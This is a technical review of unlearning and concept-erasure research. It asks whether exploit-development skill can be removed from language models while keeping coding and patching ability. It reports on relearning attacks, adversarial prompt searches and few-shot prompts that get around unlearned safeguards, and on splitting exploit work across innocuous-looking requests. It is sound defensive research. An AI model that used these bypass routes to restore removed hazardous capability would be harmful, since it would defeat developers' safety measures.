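| *Reveal and Release*, Llama-3-8B | Adjusts weights | 69.3% of problems solved, then 0.3% | Math score goes from 74.4% to 65.1% |

*Dissecting Language Models* introduced selective pruning, an early attempt to remove a skill, and tested it on models that are now several years old. The method divides each neuron's average activity on code by its average activity on other text, deletes the 2% of neurons with the highest ratios, and repeats. Lighter pruning reduced accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on general text.

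How well the abilities separated depended partly on training. Coding was easier to separate in models trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, than in the Pythia models, which were trained without it. The researchers had expected the opposite. They measured how often the model could predict the next piece of existing code, which is weak evidence about whether it could still write a program. Because of the cost, they did not test relearning.

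Li and colleagues argue that deleting neurons is too crude when neurons have several functions. Their Neuron Adjust method leaves the neurons in place and changes their activity while the model runs. To suppress coding and keep math, it fits one bell curve to a neuron's signal on coding problems and another to its signal on math problems. If a new value v fits the coding curve better, the method may replace it with

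μ(math) − σ(math) × (v − μ(code)) / σ(code)

where μ is the mean of a curve and σ its standard deviation. A signal that is unusually high for coding thus becomes one that is unusually low for math. The better v fits the coding curve relative to the math curve, the more likely the replacement. Li and colleagues applied this to between 0.5% and 3% of neurons, and found that changing more of them caused more forgetting with little effect on general knowledge.

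Languages were harder to separate. Neuron Adjust, which suppresses a skill without removing it from the weights, was fairly selective when suppressing English, Spanish or Hindi, but suppressing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also caused a large drop in performance in at least one other language.

Key Space Detection, which stops the model when its activity falls inside a box, has the best numbers in the table and is the clearest case of blocking a kind of input. In that test it had to block math as well as coding, and the math score fell from 47.5% to 8.1%. Every request gets either an error message or the original model's answer, so the math problems it still solved must have fallen outside the box. The size of the box also affects which requests it catches. In the last layer of a smaller Llama model, a box extending 15 standard deviations from the average in each dimension contained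 nearly all the math requests and none of the coding requests, but beyond 20 standard deviations it began to catch coding requests as well.

*Reveal and Release* changes the model's weights to remove its coding ability. The model first writes answers to coding prompts. The method then trains a small add-on module on those answers and subtracts it from the weights, instead of adding it as is normally done. Next, it adds a module trained on math to repair some of the damage and makes a smaller subtraction for coding.

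The intermediate scores show the two abilities affecting each other. After the first subtraction, the model solved 5.3% of coding problems and 59.6% of math problems. Adding the math module raised math to 68.2%, but it also doubled the coding score to 10.6%. The last subtraction reduced coding to 0.3% and math to 65.1%. The small rise in coding might reflect repair of general damage, but it would also be expected if coding and math shared some machinery.

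*Reveal and Release* nevertheless reports that the weight changes for coding and math were nearly at right angles, with an average overlap of 0.04. By the paper's formula, identical sets of directions would score about 0.35, and random ones in a space with 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.016. So the overlap was small, though probably above chance, and the abilities still affected each other.

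Training on problems like those in the test can also make a retained ability look better preserved than it is. When the same procedure removed coding from Mistral-7B, the math score rose from 38% to 44%. But the math module had been trained on the same type of problems as the test, which could have hidden damage to other kinds of reasoning.

As with selective pruning, it is unclear whether *Reveal and Release* removed programming ability or only the response to a certain kind of request. There is no external check to switch off, but the forget set consisted of short programming tasks, and both coding tests used the same kind of task. Testing whether the model could still read and explain code would help distinguish the two possibilities, as would measuring how quickly it relearned to code.

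Blocking can work very well when the target is narrow. *UNBIND* (2026) targets particular programs that a model has memorized, using a gate to adjust the activity of one layer without changing the weights. It reduced reproduction of the memorized code by 97% to 99%, while success on two general programming tests fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. But a model doesn't need to recite a particular program to be able to program, whereas developing exploits depends on that ability.

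### Removing a whole whose parts must stay

Selective pruning, the methods from Li and colleagues, and *Reveal and Release* each target a broad ability. To remove exploit development, a developer has to preserve the model's coding ability while removing a skill built from it. The evidence on closely related abilities is less encouraging than the results in the table.

*Dissecting Language Models* found that Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text. Li and colleagues could use selective pruning to remove math and keep coding, but when they tried to remove coding and keep math, the models produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of their neurons. They suspect that the two abilities share neurons. They say that removing one skill while keeping another that depends heavily on it would require a finer analysis than theirs.

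*Reveal and Release* includes a test on sibling tasks, which probably have more in common than coding and math. The aim was to stop a model from recognizing the names of people in a text while keeping its ability to recognize organizations, places, dates and concepts. The first subtraction reduced the score for people from 0.54 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Training on only the other four categories then raised it to 0.48. After three rounds, the score for people was 0.14, and the other scores were close to their original levels or above them. The method largely separated the sibling tasks, but training on the retained ones kept bringing back the removed one. A developer who removed exploit development and then continued to train the model on patching might also see exploit development return.

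*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) examines a much simpler case of sharing, in which two artificial tasks have one input variable in common. In a network of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for any negative input, most of the capacity went to neurons that responded to all the variables. Pruning the neurons that mattered most for one task immediately damaged the other in proportion. The paper proposes a different kind of layer to keep such tasks separate, but it would have to be in place before training.

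A composite skill may be easier to remove if it has a part that nothing else uses. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) trains networks on parity tasks joined by NAND, an operation that gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. In one experiment, a network learned a part private to one composite task before it learned a part shared with other tasks. Its error stalled at about half a bit until it learned the shared part, then fell sharply. The private part alone determines the answer when it is 0, which is half the time, and otherwise the network has to guess. In a task like this, a developer could in principle remove the private part and leave the shared one for the other tasks. The private part corresponds to the remainder, which a skill made only of shared abilities would lack.

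The networks from Michaud and colleagues would allow a direct test. A researcher could train a network on three atomic tasks and their composite, remove the composite while keeping all three atomic tasks at full accuracy, and count the examples the network needs to relearn the composite. The baseline would be the number of examples needed by a network that had learned the same atomic tasks but never seen the composite.

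## Unlearning attack skills in a trained model

Most research on unlearning attack skills measures success with questions about attacks, usually those in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. The questions test knowledge close to dangerous knowledge, because publishing truly dangerous facts would help attackers.

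### What the cyber questions test

WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark, covers four stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding flaws and preparing exploits, using the exploits, and keeping control of the machine. Li, Pan and colleagues focused on the second stage, which is often the hardest. Once someone has packaged an exploit, people with much less skill can use it.

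They reasoned that a model is less dangerous if it knows less about the components of a cyberweapon. Since some components also have harmless uses, they favored those that are mainly offensive. In effect they targeted the remainder, the part of the skill that ordinary work doesn't use. But some of the questions test whether a model can follow source code or interpret network data, which defenders need to do as much as attackers.

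Li, Pan and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. So by their own account, the benchmark doesn't test that ability. In cybersecurity, the conclusion about low scores is weaker than it looks, because a model may not need to remember a fact that it can work out from the program in front of it. They took the model's answer directly from the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, so it had no chance to reason first.

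The multiple-choice format causes other problems. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, looked at the cyber questions on which an unlearned model improved after further training. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of them, compared with 14% of the other questions, so some apparent recovery of knowledge may be better guessing. They also found that one unlearning method stopped a model from producing a harmful answer but left it able to recognize the answer in a list.

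### How RMU works

Li, Pan and colleagues also proposed a way to lower the scores. Their first version, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), pushes the model's activity on hazardous text in a direction meant to represent ignorance. To find this direction, they gave the model one prompt calling it a novice at a topic such as penetration testing and another calling it an expert, then subtracted the expert activity from the novice activity. Their later method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), uses a random direction instead and became a standard point of comparison.

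RMU works on the activations of one layer, meaning the list of numbers that the layer passes on for each word piece. Let h be the activation in the model under treatment and h₀ the activation that the original model would have produced. Before training begins, the developer picks a random direction u and a number c that sets how far to push. The loss, which training tries to reduce, has two terms:

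forget loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain set

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss pulls every activation on hazardous text toward the same point, c·u. If this loss reached zero, the later layers would receive the same activations for all hazardous text, so the model's answer could no longer depend on the content of the question. The retain loss keeps activations on other text close to their original values, and α sets its weight.

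The two terms conflict when the forget and retain sets contain similar material. In the extreme case, a passage in the forget set and a passage in the retain set produce exactly the same activation, so the model has to treat them alike. With equal amounts of each, the total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

2(h − c·u) + 2α(h − h₀) = 0, so h = (c·u + α·h₀) / (1 + α)

If α is 1, the activation ends up halfway between the two targets, and the model neither forgets the passage properly nor processes it normally. If α is 99, the activation moves only 1% of the way toward the forgetting target, and the model keeps nearly everything. Activations also depend on the preceding text, so the same line of code may produce different activations in an attack and in a bug fix. RMU can separate the two uses only to the extent that these activations differ.

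### The original results

The scores that Li, Pan and colleagues reported for CUT in 2024 looked very selective.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber, before and after | General exam, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 42.9%, 24.9% | 58.5%, 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 45.8%, 29.2% | 72.9%, 69.0% |

MMLU, the general exam, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B kept its score in college computer science, but its score in computer security fell sharply. The computer security questions are introductory, and Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method removed too much.

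The retain set helps explain the damage. It was Wikipedia text, although the team had also collected harmless computing text for the purpose. CUT worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, because similar text taught the model what it was supposed to forget. A developer who wants to remove exploit development but keep patching can't avoid using similar text.

The team also tried to recover the lost knowledge. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for prompts that would get past the model's defenses broke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps on each of two questions, but after 2,500 steps the unlearned model still produced gibberish. This is a small test, and gibberish is an odd result if the aim was a model with a novice's knowledge, because a novice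 at computer security can still write coherently about it.

### Which parts of an attack ability survive

A model can lose half its score on attack questions by forgetting a little about every subject or by forgetting some subjects completely. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNCD, a test that distinguishes these cases using cognitive diagnosis, a method from education.

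Suppose a student gets a question wrong that requires two concepts. The teacher can't tell from that answer which concept the student lacks. But if the student usually succeeds on questions that need only the first, the second is the likelier gap. Cognitive diagnosis makes this inference across thousands of answers. It starts from a table Q, which records the concepts that each question tests, and a log of right and wrong answers. It then estimates the student's mastery θ of each concept and the level β that each question demands:

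probability of a correct answer = σ(f((θ − β) ⊙ Q))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication concept by concept, so concepts the question doesn't test have no effect. The function f rises with mastery, and σ turns its output into a number between 0 and 1. The values of θ that best fit the log give a profile of what the student knows. In UNCD, the students are language models, including copies saved partway through unlearning.

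Lang and colleagues took their concepts from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, and grouped them into 13 areas. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and seven doctoral students checked them. The set includes about 26,000 easy questions on single techniques and 8,000 harder ones that describe a scenario and test about two techniques each. Another 2,000 cover ordinary computer science. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3-8B.

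| Method | Attack questions | Ordinary computer science | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 57.2% | 62.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 13.9% | 16.0% | 28.6% |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 16.8% | 30.2% | 59.8% |
| NPO with retain training | 50.1% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| RMU | 58.7% | 56.6% | 61.1% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to assign lower probability to the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as answers to avoid. Gradient ascent alone wrecked the model. The model's score on attack questions was well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

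Gradient ascent with retain training lowered the general exam score by only 2.4 points but the computer science score by 27. NPO with retain training was the most selective of these methods on Llama. It lowered the attack knowledge score by 12 points and the computer science score by 2, but the model still answered half the attack questions correctly. The same method was much less selective on Mistral-7B, where it lowered attack knowledge by 32 points and computer science by 15.

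Lang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between scores on attack questions and scores in computer science. Methods that removed more attack knowledge also removed more ordinary knowledge. Some methods damage everything, which inflates the correlation, so it doesn't prove that the two kinds of knowledge are inseparable. But none of the eight methods came close to removing only the attack knowledge.

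The profiles show uneven forgetting. After gradient ascent with retain training, Llama kept some mastery of "collection" (gathering data from a compromised system), even though its overall score was below chance. It lost much more of its mastery of "command and control" (communicating with compromised machines). NPO with retain training reduced mastery more evenly but left "reconnaissance" (gathering information about a target) largely intact. Some ordinary subjects also suffered, including data structures and computer organization, which programmers use constantly.

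Lang and colleagues used the profiles to choose a concept that had survived unlearning, then generated more forget data about it. The model's mastery of that concept fell, and its general abilities suffered slightly more damage. A developer could repeat this for each surviving concept. But a concept such as "reconnaissance" is a category of knowledge, and a low score in every category wouldn't show that the model had lost the practical skill.

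### Removing only what is specific

Sondej and Yang try to prevent collateral damage by removing shared patterns from each update before they apply it. In an example with a harmless fact, they computed an update to make a small Llama model forget that Paris is the capital of France. The same update would also weaken the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. An update can make "Paris" less likely by removing either the fact itself or the model's understanding of what a capital is.

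An update to a layer's weights is a product of two lists of numbers: the activation that enters the layer and the error signal that comes back from the output. Both lists look much the same for any sentence about a capital. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) therefore calculates the mean activation on the forget set and the directions in which activations vary the most, called principal components. If m is the direction of the mean and p₁, p₂ and so on are the components, CIR removes their contributions from an activation a:

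a′ = a − (a · m) m

a_specific = a′ − Σ (a′ · pᵢ) pᵢ

It treats the error signal the same way and multiplies the two cleaned lists to get the update. In the main experiments, Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the error signals. They stopped unlearning as soon as the model's prediction error on general text rose by 0.1%.

CIR lowered scores 80 times as much as the best earlier method on biology questions and 30 times as much on cyber questions, measured after an attempt to restore the knowledge. The conference abstract of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* gives smaller ratios, 30 for biology and 6 for cyber. The ratios are less impressive than they sound because the earlier methods lowered the scores so little. Both sets of figures show a smaller advantage for cyber. Sondej and Yang suspect that the easily guessed cyber questions are part of the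 reason. Another possibility is that cyber knowledge overlaps more with general computing, but their experiments don't test this.

CIR rests on the assumption that whatever the texts have in common is irrelevant to what the model should forget. This is reasonable for separate facts, but what all examples of exploit development have in common may be the skill itself, which CIR would then protect. Sondej and Yang acknowledge a similar difficulty with tendencies such as deceptiveness. They also started from a version of WMDP that leaves out skill-based questions, and kept only questions with short answers. Their results are therefore good evidence about deleting facts but little evidence about removing a skill.

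### Protecting the space that harmless work uses

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* starts from the abilities to keep. Its method, OBU, runs the model on harmless requests that closely resemble hazardous ones, and records the activation h that enters a layer for each of N word pieces. From these it computes

K = (1/N) Σ h hᵀ

The eigenvectors of K are directions at right angles to one another, which the method ranks by how much of the harmless activity lies along each. It keeps the smallest number of directions that together account for a chosen share of this activity, usually 95%, and puts them in a matrix V. The matrix

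P = I − V Vᵀ

then removes everything along those directions from any activation. OBU allows only updates of the form ΔW P, where ΔW is a change to the layer's weights. For an activation that lies entirely in the protected space, P h = 0, so the update has no effect, however large ΔW is.

The same algebra limits what the method can remove. Any activation from an attack has a part inside the protected space and a part outside it:

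h_attack = h_inside + h_outside, so ΔW P h_attack = ΔW h_outside

If the attack uses only directions that harmless work also uses, h_outside is zero and no permitted update can change the layer's response. For example, if harmless work uses the first two of three dimensions, an attack activation of (4, 3, 0) is protected. With (4, 3, 1), the update can act only on the third component, which accounts for 1/26 of the squared length, or about 4%.

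A developer could make ΔW larger to compensate, but harmless activity also lies partly outside the protected space. At the 95% setting, up to 5% of its squared length is outside on average, or about 22% of a typical activation's length. An update large enough to affect the attack may therefore also harm ordinary work.

The paper reports that the protected space took up only 8% of the dimensions in the layers that were changed. The other 92% were free, but free dimensions are useful only if attacks depend on them, which the count doesn't measure. The results suggest that WMDP-Cyber knowledge depends on them very little. On Qwen3.5-4B, training with OBU at the 95% setting lowered the cyber score from 49.3% to 48.0%. On Granite-4.2-3B, the cyber score fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but the general exam score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. The paper notes that general knowledge dropped wherever the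 cyber score dropped substantially.

OBU cut Qwen's rate of compliance with hazardous requests from 17.9% to 1.5%, but the rate rose to 15.8% when the prompt first showed a harmless question and answer on a matching topic. SmolLM3-3B hardly ever refused requests before or after OBU. The paper concludes that the method mostly strengthens an existing tendency to refuse and leaves the knowledge in place.

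Its measure of harmless ability is also weak, because a model passes if it complies with a harmless request, even if its answer is poor. Granite's score on this measure stayed above 99% while its score on the general exam fell by 20 points.

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* applies a simpler constraint to each weight separately. It calculates the change that would help the model forget and the change that would help it retain, and makes the first only if both point the same way:

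update = forget gradient if its sign matches the retain gradient, otherwise 0

This method has the same limit. If the forget and retain sets contained identical text, and the forget loss were the ordinary loss with its sign flipped, the two gradients would be exact opposites. No signs would match, so the method would change nothing. Training gets closer to that case as the examples of exploit development become more similar to the examples of ordinary programming.

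### From answering questions to developing exploits

The main results from Li, Pan and colleagues, Lang and colleagues, and Sondej and Yang come from testing models on questions and general text. Those for OBU also cover whether the model complies with requests. None of these results shows whether a treated model can still develop a working exploit, or whether it can still patch a flaw and write ordinary programs.

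This choice was sensible at first, because a model as small as Zephyr-7B probably had little practical skill to lose. More recent models have that skill, and a researcher could test them on exploit tasks, patching tasks and general programming before and after unlearning, with the usual tools each time.

Unlearning could lower a model's scores on questions more than its scores on practical tasks, or the reverse. A model that has forgotten the answers to WMDP-Cyber might still develop exploits by reading the target's code and running tests. Another model might keep most of the answers but fail at practical tasks because unlearning had made it slightly worse at each of many steps. That model would probably also be worse at patching vulnerabilities.

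### Relearning what the model has forgotten

Researchers have more thoroughly tested a separate question, whether the knowledge is really gone. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger introduced an influential design in 2024. They divide the facts to forget into two groups, T and V, that share as little information as possible, and unlearn both. An attacker then trains the model on T, and the researchers measure how much of V comes back. Facts in T don't reveal facts in V, so if the model knows V again, that knowledge must still have been in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deeb and Roger recovered more than 88% of the knowledge from models treated with leading methods.

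Sondej and Yang think this happens because unlearning mostly breaks general patterns that all the facts share, and training on any of the facts repairs those patterns. They ran unlearning 50 times and attacked each resulting model. Forgetting that occurred before the prediction error on retained text had risen by 0.1% generally survived the attack, while later forgetting could usually be reversed. If they are right, collateral damage is also a sign that the forgetting won't last.

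Xiao and colleagues reach a similar explanation through the principal components of the model's activity. They found that unlearning mainly changes the few components with the most variance, and that relearning often reverses over 90% of those changes. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that relearning reverses is about

1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the component's variance, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If an attack reverses 95% of the change to one component, it reverses only about 3% of the change to a component with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the largest components from the activations before it calculates the forget loss, so that unlearning acts on the small ones.

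They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B using Deeb and Roger's design, training on 80% of the facts and testing on the other 20%. "MLP breaking" in the table is a forget loss from Sondej and Yang that pushes the output of certain parts of each layer away from its original direction.

| Method | Cyber score after unlearning | Cyber score after relearning | Biology score after relearning | General exam after cyber unlearning |
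|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% (untreated) | not tested | not tested | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 29.7% | 65.0% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 26.4% | 64.7% |

After RMU, the model scored close to chance on the cyber questions and 12 points lower on the general exam, but relearning restored nearly all of the lost cyber score. Lang and colleagues, by contrast, had found that RMU removed little and did little damage. The teams used different models, data and settings, so a developer can't assume that one team's results with a method will hold for another model.

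On cyber, the original model scored 32.6 points above the 25% expected from guessing. After relearning, the RMU model had about 91% of that lead, the CIR model had 37%, and the model treated with both CIR and MCU had 20%. These are large improvements in two years, and scores on the general exam barely fell. In biology, the model treated with both methods had only about 4% of the lead, so cyber was again harder to unlearn.

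The improvement seems to come specifically from avoiding the largest components. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead, the cyber score after relearning was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. They didn't test MCU against carefully designed prompts.

OBU's relearning test is much less informative. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* reports that Qwen's cyber score did not recover during 100 steps of training on other hacking text. But unlearning had lowered the score by only about one point, so there was almost nothing to recover, and with 1,987 questions, chance alone produces errors of about that size.

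### Relearning a skill

Deeb and Roger's test works for facts because learning one fact doesn't teach another. The same reasoning doesn't apply to exploit development, because a model that practises on one set of flaws can get better at exploiting others. If it improves on the second set, the skill may have survived unlearning, or the model may have used its programming ability to learn something new. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison with a model that never had the skill.

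MUDMAN's tests come closer to this problem because one of them targets a skill, writing Python. During unlearning, the method repeatedly trains a copy of the model on Python, as an attacker would, and uses the copy to work out what to change in the original. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* suggests that ordinary unlearning leaves the relevant parts of the network inactive, so further unlearning can't locate them, and that training the copy reactivates them.

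The experiments used three models with between 14 million and about a billion weights. Almost all the methods tested made the models worse at predicting code, but relearning usually restored their performance at once. MUDMAN resisted relearning about 40% better than TAR, a leading earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker. Checking the sign of each update accounted for most of the gain.

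MUDMAN made the loss of a broad skill harder to reverse, at least in small models. But the retain set was Wikipedia text, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted code, not whether they could solve programming problems. The coding test did not require a model to keep part of its programming ability while losing the rest. To remove exploit development with this method, a developer would have to include ordinary code in the retain set, which would make many more of the forget and retain gradients conflict.

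## Removing a combination of concepts from image models

Image generators can be used to test whether a model can lose a combination of concepts but keep each concept in it, which the unlearning experiments on attack knowledge never required. A developer can forbid pictures of children drinking wine, then check whether the model still draws children, wine, and each of them with other things. These checks cover three of the four requirements for successful removal, but not the requirement that the skill doesn't return. A person can also usually tell from a picture whether the removal failed.

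### How text steers an image model

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture is left. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe how this works in Stable Diffusion, the family of models that most of the research uses. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. Layers called cross-attention pass these to a network that predicts, at each step, which part of the current image is noise. The network makes one prediction N with the prompt and one without it, and the model exaggerates the difference:

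guided prediction = N(no prompt) + a × (N(prompt) − N(no prompt)), where a > 1

Concept erasure aims to stop an image model from producing an unwanted concept when the prompt names it. A typical method trains the network until its prediction for "Van Gogh" matches the original network's prediction for "artist". Other methods calculate the new weights directly, or leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model generates the image.

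*VisualErase* (2026) says many existing methods redirect a prompt toward other concepts, which doesn't prove that the model can no longer draw the original one. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model less likely to generate a concept and interfering with the guidance that leads to it. It also reports a tension between causing few side effects and resisting prompts designed to get around the erasure.

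### Forbidding a pair and keeping its elements

In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) define concept combination erasing. They give each picture a theme, such as "underage drinking", that many combinations of ordinary concepts can express. Erasing only "kids drink wine" would therefore still let the model draw "boys drink beer". The developer has to change the weights so that the model rarely draws the forbidden theme but draws all other themes nearly as well as before.

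Their method, CoGFD, therefore begins by looking for other descriptions of the same theme. One copy of GPT-4 builds a graph around the forbidden phrase and another checks it. The graph records equivalent phrases ("children consume wine"), more specific ones ("minor imbibes wine") and the elements of the combination (kid, drink, wine). In one case the first copy proposed "youth drinks beverage", and the second corrected it to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages" because the original wording also covered non-alcoholic drinks. The process can then start again from one of the new phrases.

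The next step is to separate the combination from its elements. Let D(p) be the total difference between the noise predictions of the edited and original models for a prompt p. CoGFD trains the model to reduce

loss = α × exp(−D(combination)) + (1 − α) × exp(sum of D over the elements)

The first term shrinks as the model's response to the combination moves away from the original, and the second grows if its response to any element moves. With α set to 0.1, as in the experiments, the loss starts at 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Changing the response to the combination can lower the loss by at most 0.1. If the responses to the elements move by a total of more than about 0.105, the second term alone exceeds 1, so the loss is higher than if the model had not changed. The loss therefore allows little change in the responses to the elements, at least for the prompts in the graph.

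CoGFD calculates D only over the early steps of generation, which determine the main structures in a picture. Later steps fill in detail. Nie and colleagues reasoned that a forbidden combination consists of main structures appearing together, so the model has to change in the early steps.

They tested the design on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with CLIP scores, which measure how similar a picture is to a description, not what percentage of pictures are successful.

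| Version | Match to the forbidden combination | Match to its elements |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| CoGFD | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| CoGFD without the links to elements | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| CoGFD without equivalent phrases | 27.7 | 28.1 |
| CoGFD on the last quarter of steps instead of the first | 31.0 | 30.2 |

The score for the combination fell about six and a half times as much as the score for the elements. Without the links to elements, the method had no elements to protect, so it damaged them much more. Training on the last quarter of steps barely affected the combination.

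A harder test is whether the model can still draw each element in other pairings. Nie and colleagues chose 100 combinations of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in sketch style. For each one, they trained the model until a classifier recognized neither the object nor the style in pictures of the forbidden pair, although losing either one would have been enough to break up the pair. They then asked for the same object in other styles and the same style with other objects, and did the same for five earlier erasure methods.

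| Method | Object recognized in other styles | Style recognized on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| CoGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| CA | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| FMN | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

SalUn kept most of the object and lost more than half of the style, while FMN did more damage to the object. Both removed the pair largely by damaging one of its elements. This is like stopping a language model from writing exploits by making it worse at programming. CoGFD mostly avoided this damage, although it still lost five to seven percentage points on each element.

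The method also worked on descriptions it wasn't trained on. For each of ten harmful themes, Nie and colleagues erased one combination and tested 99 others that express the same theme. People who looked at the pictures judged far fewer of them inappropriate after CoGFD than after any of the other methods. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 30.9 to 30.7. These are good results on an old and fairly weak model, but Nie and colleagues didn't test how easily further training would bring the combination back.

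### A less favorable test

CoGFD did much worse when another team tried it on SDXL, a larger model. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on pairs of concepts that are harmless separately but convey something harmful together. An automated judge checked which concepts each picture contained. The table shows the results for CoGFD and KSCU, which suppressed the forbidden pairs most.

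| Share of prompts for which the model drew everything requested | Original SDXL | CoGFD | KSCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden pair | 81.3% | 69.6% | 61.0% |
| Single concepts | 95.9% | 95.4% | 91.3% |
| Ordinary combinations | 89.8% | 89.6% | 88.2% |
| Other risky pairs, sharing no concept with the forbidden one | 88.5% | 74.5% | 71.4% |

CoGFD preserved single concepts and ordinary combinations almost perfectly, but the model still drew the forbidden pair for more than two thirds of the prompts. Scores on other risky pairs fell slightly more than the score on the forbidden one. The erasure may have spread to similar scenes or made unusual scenes harder to draw. Damage to the weights probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because giving SDXL a system prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, lowered the score on those other pairs by ten points.

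Zhang and colleagues used each method's default settings, and most of the methods were designed for an older version of Stable Diffusion, so careful tuning might improve the results. Their concept pairs also differ from the cats and sketches because the harm depends on how people interpret the scene. When the CoGFD model drew both concepts, the judge still classed the picture as harmful about 88% of the time, compared with 94% for the original model.

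### What happens to neighboring concepts

Erasing a single concept raises some of the same problems, because each concept includes narrower ones and appears in many combinations. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods on 5,056 prompts, with four pictures per prompt. They built the prompts from 79 everyday objects and their sizes, colors and materials. Erasing "car" should also remove red cars and small wooden cars, but leave buses.

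The original model drew the target and its variants about 93% of the time, and after erasure this fell to between 23% and 34%, depending on the method. But the rate for concepts outside the target also fell, from 92% to between 53% and 67%, and it fell most for those closest to the target. In one example, all the methods erased "bird", but the models could still draw a red bird. In another, erasing "blue couch" left every model unable to draw a blue chair. This resembles the problem of exploit development and patching, since the chair is harmless but shares an element with the erased combination.

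Erasing a broad category worked worst. For instance, models with "vehicle" erased still drew cars and bicycles. In eight of 11 categories, prompts for members of the category bypassed the erasure about 80% of the time or more. Image models can therefore regenerate erased concepts from concepts they retain.

Erasure also made the model transfer attributes from one object to another more often. When a prompt described the target with an attribute and then named a second object, the attribute appeared on the second object 35% of the time in the original model and 52% to 61% of the time after erasure. For example, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird, which a test that only counted benches and birds would not detect.

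Saha and colleagues got better results by erasing the variants of a target one after another than by erasing them all at once. For some targets, the models still drew the object after being trained to erase all 63 variants at once, so a complete list of forbidden descriptions is not enough if the training method is ineffective.

*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) addresses two of these side effects with a method called HGSS. It erases one concept from prompts that mention several, so it doesn't attempt the task CoGFD was designed for. HGSS uses a dictionary of word relations to recognize that a poodle is a mammal, and a rule stops it from treating a baseball bat as one. It then edits the numbers that represent the prompt and, during the early steps of image generation, tries to keep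 each remaining adjective attached to its noun.

On the prompts from Saha and colleagues, the model still generated members of an erased category 10% of the time with HGSS, compared with 30% for the method HGSS builds on and 81% to 84% for the six earlier methods. With HGSS, the model put attributes on the wrong object 38% of the time, close to the original model's 35%. But it generated only 30% of the related concepts that should have been kept, about as poor a result as that of the method HGSS builds on. This figure is not directly comparable with those for the earlier methods because the sets of retained concepts differ.

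When Dai and colleagues used only the part that finds hidden references to the target, retention dropped to 21%, so catching more forms of the target meant retaining fewer of its neighbors. Adding the part that keeps adjectives attached to their nouns only brought retention back to its earlier level of 30%. HGSS also leaves the concept in the model's weights.

### Why a sequence is harder to forbid than a picture

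The object and style results are a partial counterexample to the argument that a model keeps a composite skill as long as it keeps the abilities the skill is built from. The model trained with CoGFD kept most of its ability to draw an object and a style, and it could combine each of them with other things, but it no longer combined the forbidden pair. So a developer can remove one particular combination from a model without removing its general ability to combine things.

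This worked for a conjunction, where two or more elements must be present together. The elements all appear in one prompt and one picture, in no particular order, and anyone can check the picture for them. Exploit development is a sequence in which each step uses the result of the one before. A user can spread the steps over many requests, and each may look like it came from a programmer doing ordinary maintenance.

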